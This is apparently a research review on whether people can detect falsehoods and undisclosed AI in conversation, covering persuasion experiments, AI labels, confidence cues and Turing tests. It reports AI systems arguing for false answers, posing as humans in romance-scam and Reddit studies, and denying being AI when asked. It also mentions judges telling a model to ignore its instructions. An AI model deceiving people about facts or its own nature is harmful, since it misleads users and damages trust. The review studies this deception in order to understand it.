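Some false answers were hard even for the AI to defend. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough question by then. On the questions that both models discussed, GPT-4.5 had given up in 4.6% of the conversations where it was arguing for a falsehood. If newer models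 follow their instructions more reliably, users will less often be alerted to a false answer by the AI giving up on it.

On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The AI persuaded 78% when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If sticking with one's own answer counts as detecting a falsehood, people's discernment (d′) was about 0.83 with human advisers and 0.44 with the AI, though this difference could be chance. People were also much readier to accept the AI's arguments, with a response bias (c) of about +0.55, compared with −0.03 for human advisers. This greater readiness fits the rest of the experiment.

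In the experiments without feedback, people were less likely to accept the AI's false arguments than its true ones in the early conversations. The more worrying result is that this didn't make them more sceptical of the AI at the end. This fits Levine's expectation that suspicion fades without further evidence, but participants weren't in a truth-default state, since the instructions had told them to think critically and they had to judge every answer. Jones and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

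### Why feedback is scarce

Earlier research on human advisers was more encouraging. Yaniv and Kleinberger found in 2000 that people guessing the dates of historical events could recognise good advisers without feedback. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 clearly doesn't know the answer. When there are only two possible answers, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a wrong one rarely looks absurd. Questions to chatbots are often open-ended, so users who already know something about the subject might notice more errors than Jones's participants did.

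Feedback sometimes comes at once. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula that counts orders over £100. The formula returns zero, although several such orders are visible on the screen. The chatbot suggests another formula, which also returns zero. If the user was initially 90% sure that the chatbot gets 90% of such formulas right, and otherwise thought it got only half of them right, each failure is five times as likely under the worse possibility. The odds in the chatbot's favour fall from 9 to 1.8 and then to 0.36. After two failures, the user should be only about 26% sure that it is the better kind of assistant. (A formula that leaves out the last ten rows might return a believable number, and then the user would learn nothing.)

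Suppose the same person asks why a friend sent a curt message. The chatbot says the friend is probably hurt about a cancelled dinner and recommends apologising. The user apologises, and the friend replies, "No worries!" A hurt friend might write that, but so might one who had just been busy. If the reply is equally likely either way, the user's confidence should stay at 90%. The friend may never mention it again, so the user could ask for a hundred such interpretations without learning how many were wrong.

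Most advice falls somewhere between these cases. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late and depend on many other things. A person who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the chatbot's changes to their CV were the reason. A single answer can also mix good and bad advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with help from a language model or another source of their choice. The University of Oxford reports that the models' answers were often mixed in this way, which made it hard for people to identify the best course of action.

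### How many people follow the advice

The best evidence on whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice comes from a British trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). A representative sample of 2,302 people talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed personal problems said they had followed the AI's advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) gives higher figures for the trial, with up to 79% of 6,474 participants following the advice.

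The researchers had told participants to treat the advice with caution. Giving the AI personal details about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were no less likely to follow advice that had larger or less reversible consequences. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

These are self-reports, and 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed the AI's advice, so part of the headline figure may reflect small suggestions or a tendency to say yes. Following the advice was also usually reasonable. A safety filter replaced potentially harmful messages before participants saw them, and a later review found only 0.09% of the AI's messages potentially harmful. The trial therefore shows that people readily act on advice from a mostly sound source, but not whether they would have noticed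 an unreliable one.

People may learn little about whether to trust an AI from the results of following its personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting difference in well-being between people who had discussed their problems with an AI and people who had discussed their hobbies. If the advice made no measurable difference on average, many participants probably had little to judge it by.

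### Confidence as a misleading signal

When people can't check an answer, they may judge it by how confident it sounds. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the psychologist Danny Oppenheimer suggests that when an AI states an answer confidently, users may not be sceptical enough of it, even if it seems "a bit fishy". In truth-default theory, this would mean that a confident tone could stop a weak trigger from making someone suspicious.

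People also judge machines to be more confident than their behavior warrants. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments with between 52 and 113 participants each. In the first, participants tried to spot a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. They then watched another person and a robot do the same task, and rated how confident each seemed about every choice. Participants rated the robot as more confident, even though the researchers had generated its choices and response times in the same way as the person's.

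The result held when the machine was a "computer algorithm" and when the task was a general knowledge quiz, but it was smaller when the task was judging emotions. The final experiment changed what participants believed about the agents' abilities and showed that these beliefs helped to cause the illusion. People seem to reason that a machine is probably right and must therefore be sure. A user who then believes a chatbot because it seems sure is treating their own assumption that it is right as evidence that it is right.

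HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* reports that participants thought faster agents were more confident, even when this wasn't justified. A chatbot's speed depends partly on which model is running and how busy the servers are, so it is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. But these experiments used brief choices rather than conversations, and a chatbot's wording might matter more than its speed.

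Language models have some information about which of their answers are likely to be wrong, but it doesn't necessarily reach the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compares models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. The calibration gap concerns whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is close to what d′ measures. People did worse than the models on both when they read the models' ordinary explanations. When the researchers chose explanations to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's confidence was generally still less well calibrated than the models'.

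Numerical confidence scores can also help. Fregosi, Campagner and Cabitza (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's advice and found that well-calibrated scores improved their decisions. Such signals could partly replace feedback, because users get them with the answer and don't have to wait for the result. But they come from the same system as the advice, and someone who instructs an assistant to mislead its users can also instruct it to sound certain.

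## Whether it matters that the partner is known to be a machine

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the participants who talked with the AI adviser realised that it was an AI, but it still persuaded people more often than the human advisers did. Recognising a machine evidently doesn't stop people from believing it, but it might make them believe it less. To test this, researchers give everyone the same kind of messages and vary only who people think is writing them.

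### Why a machine might be trusted more, less or the same

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people treat computers as social actors. In one experiment, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they gave the rating on that computer than on another computer or on paper, as if they were being polite, though they didn't think the computer had feelings. Nass and his colleagues attributed this to social habits that people apply without thinking when a machine has features such as language and turn-taking. If believing what one is told is such a habit, people should extend the truth-default to a chatbot much as they do to a stranger, and telling them it is a machine should make little difference.

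The media scholar S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people also use a machine heuristic, a mental shortcut of assuming that a machine has the qualities of machines in general, such as precision and a lack of personal opinions. This could help explain algorithm appreciation, the finding by Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) that people gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. An apparent motive to lie is one of Levine's triggers for doubt, so people should be more willing to believe a speaker they think has no motives.

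Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster over it, even when the algorithm had been more accurate. *The reputational and ethical consequences of deceptive chatbot use*, a 2023 paper, gives this as one reason chatbots become less effective once people realise they are machines. Every chatbot eventually makes a mistake, and people judge a machine more harshly for it than they would a person.

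The same person can show both the machine heuristic and algorithm aversion, because the first is partly about motives and the second is mostly about competence. Someone might think that a chatbot has no reason to mislead anyone and also that it often gets things wrong. The first belief would raise their trust and the second would lower it, so an experiment that measured only overall trust might find no effect.

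### Early signs that disclosure was costly

Two experiments from 2019 suggested that telling people they are dealing with an AI has a large effect. In one, Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls that a financial company made to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as experienced salespeople. When the chatbot disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%, and customers were curter and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

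Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but only if the partners thought they were playing with a person.

Neither experiment measured belief. A customer may hang up without deciding that the caller is lying, and a player may betray a bot because doing so hurts nobody.

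Later studies of written messages gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people who knew a source was an AI thought it less competent, but rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. In another, readers disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from an AI, and in a third they judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI. But how persuasive readers think an argument is can differ from how much it changes their minds.

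### The same argument with a different author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, directly measured how much people changed their minds. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone then read a message in favour of the policy, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written the message, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

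On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100. They raised it by one point less under the AI label than under the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points under the AI label to a gain of 0.8, so at worst the label removed about 30% of the average effect. Results were almost identical with the AI label and with no label. The labels also made no reliable difference to how accurate people thought the message was.

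About 95% of participants who saw the AI label believed it, and 89% of those who saw the human label believed that. Among participants who believed their label, the AI's disadvantage was slightly larger, at 1.8 points, and was borderline statistically significant. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, by about three points, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons and needs to be replicated.

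Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people had strong views on and corrected the factual errors in the messages, so their experiment can't show whether a label helps people reject something false. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* comes closer to testing this, because it used a misleading article. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, the article influenced readers' reasoning whether they thought a person or an AI had written it.

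### Conversations with an "expert"

A partner's identity might matter more in a conversation, where people have to answer back and may not want to admit to another person that they were wrong. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Each described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then tried to talk them out of it in two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with an expert. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

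Belief fell by an average of 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a reliable difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. It favoured the explanation in which neither label nor style mattered by about 518,000 to 1. The ratio is this large partly because the rival explanation had six extra terms, and the ratio grows with each term the simpler explanation does without. Spread evenly, it comes to about 9 to 1 per term, which is good evidence against a large effect of the label but doesn't rule out a small one.

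An "expert" need not be human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described a human partner, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

*Artificial Influence?*, by Goel and colleagues, studied 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief, and labelled the conversation partner more explicitly. According to Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, participants talked with ChatGPT for five rounds or five minutes, believing it was a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. The conversations generally made people less certain of their false beliefs, and this didn't seem to depend on AI having any special credibility. Boissin and colleagues cite the study as finding that the messages were more persuasive when labelled as coming from a human expert, so the label may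 have had some effect.

### A topic where the label did matter

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, repeated the experiment with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes towards the vaccine. They expected these people to be more open to an AI than to a person, because they might feel less pressured by a machine, worry less about losing face, and think it more neutral.

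The final sample had 554 participants. A control group chatted about an unrelated topic, while the others debated their theory with Claude Sonnet 4 for three rounds. Some of these knew they were talking with an AI. The rest thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this convincing. Belief fell by about 13 points when the partner was presented as human and 7 points when it was presented as an AI, the opposite of what Ballot and colleagues had predicted.

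The size of this difference is uncertain because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of those who would otherwise have been in the human-label group. Those who remained may have been more trusting, while the AI-label group had no such filter. The average change in the human-label group would have been about 11 points if the 87 had changed their beliefs as much as the AI-label group did, and just under 9 points if they hadn't changed them at all. That would still have been more than in the AI-label group, but perhaps only slightly. Boissin and colleagues kept such doubters in their main analysis, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

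Ballot and colleagues suggest that people rely more on information about the source when a topic affects them personally, and that people had become warier of AI since the earlier study. Either could be true, but the two experiments differed in both the topic's personal relevance and when they were run. They also described the human differently, and someone who distrusts official advice about vaccines may well see a student as more neutral than an "expert".

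Perceived neutrality does seem to matter. Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, by about half a standard deviation, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference in belief change. They also saw the AI as a greater threat to their freedom to decide. Within the AI-label group, people who thought more highly of machines rated the AI as more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their beliefs more (0.33). The machine heuristic predicts this pattern, but in the group as a whole the heuristic was too weak to give the AI an advantage. The researchers asked participants what they thought of machines only after the debate, so being persuaded may have improved their opinion.

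A machine's reputation for neutrality can also change. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 study, used a treatment meant to make people see a language model as politically biased. People given the stronger version rated the model 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive and trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less. For some people, the word "AI" may already suggest that somebody has an agenda, and so could be a weak trigger for suspicion.

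### Trust in an answer and closeness to a partner

The label has clearer effects when researchers ask people how they feel about what they read or whom they talked to. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 142 people each read six answers to health questions, such as what to do about a burn. Some participants read answers by health professionals and others read answers by GPT-4. In both groups, three answers were labelled as coming from an AI and three as coming from human professionals. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 5.

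| Who wrote the answer | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 4.01 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 | 4.07 | 3.87 |

People trusted answers less when they were labelled as AI, but they trusted the answers GPT-4 had actually written slightly more than those the professionals had written. Both effects appeared for general questions, symptoms and treatments. Even the least trusted combination of author and label scored well above the middle of the scale, so the AI label reduced trust a little without making people distrustful.

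Participants saw both labels in quick succession, which may have exaggerated the difference. Someone who reads "AI" above one answer and "human professional" above the next might reasonably think the researchers want different ratings. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, each person saw only one label, and the label didn't affect how accurate they thought the message was. Someone using a chatbot at home likewise has no human answer to compare with the chatbot's.

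People's feelings towards a conversation partner also depend on whether the partner is labelled as a human or an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) used a procedure in which strangers become closer by answering increasingly personal questions. German university students exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers had in fact been written in advance, some by real students and some by an older language model, PaLM 2, writing as fictional students.

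In the 334 conversations on personal topics, average closeness was 4.17 when students thought their partner was human and 3.72 when they thought it was an AI. They also wrote about 8% less to a partner they thought was an AI. The partner's prepared answers were the same under both labels, so they can't explain the difference. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people were less motivated to engage with an AI, and students who wrote more did feel closer to their partner.

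Closeness still grew under both labels, by 1.03 points when students thought their partner was an AI and 1.21 when they thought it was human. As Nass and Reeves would have expected, the students reacted socially to a partner they thought was a machine, though a little less strongly than to one they thought was human. When students thought everyone was human, they felt closer to the language model's characters than to the real students (4.48 against 3.85), probably because the characters revealed more about themselves.

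### Which reactions depend on the label

These experiments used different scales, but dividing each difference by the standard deviation makes the results roughly comparable. The figure for Gallegos and colleagues is estimated from their standard error.

| Experiment | What people reported or did | Loss under the AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Change in support for a policy | 0.06, not reliable |
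| Boissin and colleagues | Change in an unsupported belief | No reliable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Change in a COVID-19 conspiracy belief | 0.30 |
| Sun and colleagues | Trust in a health answer | 0.39 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner | 0.25 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Length of replies | 0.25 |

Labels affected trust, closeness and effort, but usually had little effect on whether an argument changed people's minds. This is probably because a person can assess an argument for paying student athletes without knowing who wrote it, whereas closeness is a feeling about the partner. The COVID-19 experiment was an exception. Its participants already distrusted much of the evidence the model presented, so they may have relied more on what they thought of the speaker.

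The pattern also helps explain the old sales experiment. Luo's customers could hang up and never hear the argument. Experiments on belief pay people to finish the conversation, so they mostly don't measure this effect. But people don't always avoid the AI. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more people dropped out when they thought they were talking with an expert (47.5%) than with an AI (42.7%).

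An AI label might therefore protect some people from a deceptive chatbot by making them less willing to talk to it, but they would also lose the help of honest chatbots. None of these experiments shows that people get better at telling true statements from false ones when they know the speaker is a machine.

### Whether people think a machine can lie

An AI label might also fail to make people suspicious because they don't think machines can lie. Zhan and colleagues argue that ChatGPT can't lie because it doesn't know whether its statements are true.

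Most people seem to accept that a robot can lie. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, described deception by artificial agents to 399 participants. They were willing to attribute an intention to deceive to a robot, and they called its statement a lie and blamed it for lying about as readily as they would a person.

People don't necessarily think about who might be behind a machine's deception. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study, included a story in which a woman's care robot made a deceptive claim about the outside world. When asked whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive, 132 participants (78.6%) named nobody, and only 36 mentioned a programmer or developer. A care robot's lie may seem well-meant, and people might think of the company sooner if a shop's robot lied about a price. But somebody always gives the machine its hidden objective, and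 people who see the deception as the machine's own may never ask whose interests it serves.

People can connect a chatbot's deception to the people behind it when asked who is responsible. When Zhan and colleagues asked ChatGPT users who was responsible for its deceptive answers, respondents named its developers and the platforms that host it, and to a lesser extent its users.

Participants' comments to Sun and colleagues suggest that their doubts about AI had little to do with lying. One worried that an AI learns from many online sources, some of them not factual, which is a doubt about competence. Another trusted professionals because they have "moral and professional obligations about not giving misinformation". That is closer to a doubt about the AI's honesty, but thinking that an AI lacks a reason to tell the truth is different from suspecting that it has a reason to lie.

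### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge the honesty of the same true and deceptive statements, attributed either to a human or to an AI. That comparison would directly test whether people extend the truth-default to machines, whereas ratings of trust, closeness and accuracy are only indirect evidence.

In *Deception detection in educational AI*, a small study, Japanese middle-school pupils judged whether a robot was telling the truth. Most said it was, and their answers did not differ significantly between true and deceptive content. But the study had no human speaker for comparison, so the pupils might have believed a teacher just as readily.

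A suitable experiment could use advertisements for second-hand laptops. Researchers would test the laptops and tell the sellers about any faults. The sellers would write the descriptions, choose whether to hide a fault, and earn more if the laptop sold. This would meet Levine's three conditions for good research material. Researchers would tell half the buyers that the sellers wrote the descriptions, and the other half that a shop's AI assistant did. Each buyer should see only one label, to avoid the contrast between labels in the health experiment.

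Buyers would write down their thoughts about a description before anyone mentioned honesty. If they raised the possibility of deception equally rarely under both labels, that would be good evidence that the default covers machines too. The researchers would then ask them to judge whether each description was honest or deceptive, and calculate discernment (d′) and response bias (c) for each label.

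Since the words would be the same, d′ should hardly differ unless the label changed which details people paid attention to. The theories mainly predict differences in c. Suppose buyers judged the human sellers as Bond and DePaulo's average judge would, calling 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths deceptive (a c of about +0.18). If they thought machines had no motives, they might call only 30% of the lies and 23% of the truths deceptive under the AI label. Then d′ would still be about 0.2, but c would rise to about +0.63. Buyers who expected machines to deceive them would have a lower c for machines than for human sellers, and buyers who treated computers as social actors would have about the same c for both.

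The researchers should also ask buyers, in a separate question, whether each description was accurate. A buyer might think that the AI was probably wrong about the battery but that nobody meant to mislead them. An overall trust score would not distinguish this from suspicion of deception. Buyers who doubted the label should stay in the main analysis, because removing them from only one group would leave the same uncertainty as in the COVID-19 experiment.

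## When a machine passes for a person or is suspected of being one

The experiments on labels told participants who or what was supposedly writing to them. Ordinary messages come without a label, and people seem to rely on a second default, presuming that a partner is who they appear to be. Research confederates depend on this presumption when they pose as participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them. Levine calls this pretence identity deception. A confederate may tell no other lie all session, and because nobody actually says that the confederate is just another participant, the listener has no particular statement to doubt.

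The truth-default also helps a chatbot pass for a person. Until a few years ago, practically every fluent personal message had a human author, so people were almost always right to assume one. AI has quickly made that assumption less reliable, and people's expectations may not have caught up.

### Messages that nobody thinks to question

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. The email, written by ChatGPT, was a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback. The researchers told some participants nothing about who wrote it, and nothing in the study's title or instructions suggested AI. They told the others that Alex had written every word, that a chatbot had written all of it, or that it could be either. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence,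 and the researchers combined the ratings into one standardised score.

| What participants knew about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | +0.39 |
| It could be either | +0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |

People who didn't know who had written the email rated Alex as highly as people who knew that Alex had. People rated Alex lower when the researchers merely raised the possibility of AI use, so the high ratings in the first group suggest that readers seldom thought of it on their own. This evidence is indirect, since a reader could think of AI and dismiss the idea without lowering the rating.

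Knowing that a chatbot wrote the email lowered the score by 1.69 standard deviations, more than four times the largest effect in the experiments on labels. A thank-you note, unlike an argument, matters largely because the sender made the effort to write it.

Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely people thought it was that AI had written the email. They treated the "could be either" score as a weighted average of the scores for a known human and a known chatbot, which gives a probability of about 19%. They consider people's impressions too positive, noting that 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the past two weeks. But someone who used AI for one message in that time may have written dozens without it, so 19% could be a fair guess, or even too high. The same calculation for people who knew nothing about the author gives roughly zero, which is harder to defend.

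Dolan (2026), in *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment seven months later that had the same results, with 654 people and new messages that included a texted apology and a dating profile. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, which surprised the researchers. The senders were imaginary, though, and participants couldn't write back. A conversation might give them more chances to notice AI use.

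### A week with two strangers

In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested a much longer deception. They were studying romance-baiting, in which criminals befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. To find out whether AI could do the befriending, they recruited volunteers for a study of "how people form relationships online". Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. One partner was a person and the other was an AI system, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors, delayed its replies, went offline at night and sometimes started conversations.

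The 22 people who finished the week trusted the AI more than the human partner (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for how dependable the partner seemed. Participants sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% installed it for the AI, compared with 18% for the person.

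Those percentages represent about ten people and four people. Everyone dealt with both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who complied with the person also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game from the person and a productivity tool from the AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training who took part as part of their job. Professional scammers might be more attentive, so the study is better evidence that an AI posing as a person can win trust than that it does so better than they do.

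Some participants had doubts. One wondered whether the partner was an AI because he was so nice, and asked if he was using AI to reply. The partner said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the AI forgot a participant's name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to settle the matter. Levine expects suspicion to fade when people find no evidence for it, but here the evidence that reassured them came from the partner they suspected.

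After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained real clues, which participants had noticed without seeing what they meant. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That can explain why the clues seemed obvious afterwards, but not why people were right. The task had also become much easier, because participants no longer had to think of the possibility themselves and only had to decide which of two partners was more like a machine.

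### Undisclosed AI outside the laboratory

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, most of them survivors of human trafficking. From late 2024 the researchers asked about AI, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they had used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to translate messages, polish them and draft replies from the chat history. Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, partly because forced labour was still cheaper. The interviewees came through charities and personal contacts, so they may not represent the whole industry. But their accounts suggest that a victim can correctly believe they are talking to a person without realising that ChatGPT helped write the messages.

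Asking a chatbot whether it is an AI may not help. Gressel and colleagues gave three models the instructions from their experiment and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model identified itself as an AI in any of the 300 tests. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

A better-known case took place on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling users. Some of the accounts invented personal histories, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. The researchers said that no user had raised the concern that AI was writing the comments, though some may have suspected it without posting. Users had come to the forum to examine arguments closely,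 but they apparently paid much less attention to who was writing them.

### When people have to decide

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, removes the second default. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, knowing that one is a machine, and has to say which is the person. Because the judge must choose exactly one, a general readiness to call partners human can't affect the result. If judges are right only half the time, they can't tell the person from the machine.

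Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 five-minute games with students and people recruited online, and later ran a 15-minute version. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a test in Finnish with no time limit. They expected the model to fail because it had less Finnish than English to learn from and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal language.

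| Test | Machine | Time limit | Judges who took the machine for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 5 minutes | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, minimal instructions | 5 minutes | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, playing a character | 5 minutes | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, playing a character | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2, playing a character | None | 44% (8% undecided) |

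Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Judges comparing it with a real person then picked it as the human 73% of the time, twice as often as without the instructions. Guessing would have produced about 50%, so the judges were responding to a real difference between the two partners and drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

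The Finnish result is less certain because there were only 36 judges. Their answers are compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) report a contrary result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the model for a person. They conclude that claims of machines passing the test are premature. That was a fair objection to five-minute games, but they tested GPT-4, which is much older than the models that have passed since. The Finnish games also had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

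Time may matter less than how much the partners write. The Finnish judges asked about five questions each, while the WhatsApp volunteers had a week of messages to think back over. Jones and Bergen found no sign that judges did better in games with more messages, but none of their games was nearly as long as a week of conversation.

People are better at detecting AI in some other tasks. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 people mostly couldn't tell an AI's decisions in economic games from a human's, but they usually could once they read the written reasons for those decisions. *A moral Turing test* found that people recognised AI-written moral judgements more often than chance, even after the researchers had made the writing more human. So people can still recognise a machine from its writing, especially if nobody has instructed it on how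 to pass for a person. Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to help much, since neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made judges more accurate in Jones and Bergen's tests.

### The cues people rely on

Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the machine's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore those instructions. Few judges tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. To explain their verdicts, judges most often cited writing style, such as a typing error, but a partner not knowing something was a more reliable sign. A few judges took ELIZA for a person because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

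The Finnish judges also relied on style, but when they based a decision on language, they were wrong more often than right. In 23 cases a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign that the writer was human. Two of those decisions were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In one case the judge cited a missing comma and a slangy verb, both in the machine's text. The judges did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, but those who did this at least once were less confident in their final answers.

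In earlier studies of this kind, the impostors were people from outside a community, and language was the most accurate cue. A language model can easily pick up the local slang that human outsiders struggle with. Segersven and Henttonen had the model write its own instructions, which included using incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions.

Readers in the Finnish study wrongly took careless writing as a sign of a human author, but a few years earlier people had made the opposite mistake. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), readers of short self-descriptions were 5% more likely to attribute a text to AI if it contained grammatical problems, although such texts were 15% less likely to come from AI. They also thought first-person language and mentions of family sounded human. When the researchers selected AI texts that fitted readers' expectations,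 readers judged them human 65.7% of the time, more often than they did texts written by people.

These cues resemble the nervous manner people expect of liars, but they are even less dependable, because whoever writes a machine's instructions can add them. A cue that works this year may stop working once enough people know about it.

### When honest people come under suspicion

A judge in a Turing test who mistakes the machine for the person also takes the person for a machine. Judges did this in 185 of the 254 games that pitted a human against GPT-4.5 playing a character, even though the people in those games were trying to prove that they were human.

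In everyday life, such mistakes mostly reduce trust. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans. In the first experiment, some participants believed the hosts had written all the profiles, while others believed an AI had written them all. Both groups rated the hosts' trustworthiness at an average of 66.6 out of 100. In two further experiments, participants believed some profiles were written by hosts and others by AI, and they trusted hosts less when they suspected AI had written the profile. The researchers named this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

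Their most striking figure is a 16.6-point gap between hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely human-written" and those whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated". This probably exaggerates the effect of suspicion, because someone who dislikes a profile may be more inclined to think a machine wrote it. The third experiment gives a better estimate because it randomly assigned people to believe either that all the profiles were human or that some came from AI. The second belief lowered scores for the most AI-like profiles by three to five points compared with the others. That loss is modest, but people had written every profile that was suspected. Different readers also tended to suspect the same profiles, so in real life the same honest people might face suspicion repeatedly because of how they write.

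The first experiment found no penalty for AI, while Zhu and Molnar found a very large one. The results probably differ because the Airbnb participants thought the website wrote everyone's profile, so they could infer nothing about a particular host from the use of AI. In Zhu and Molnar's study, however, Alex had apparently chosen to let a chatbot write to a friend.

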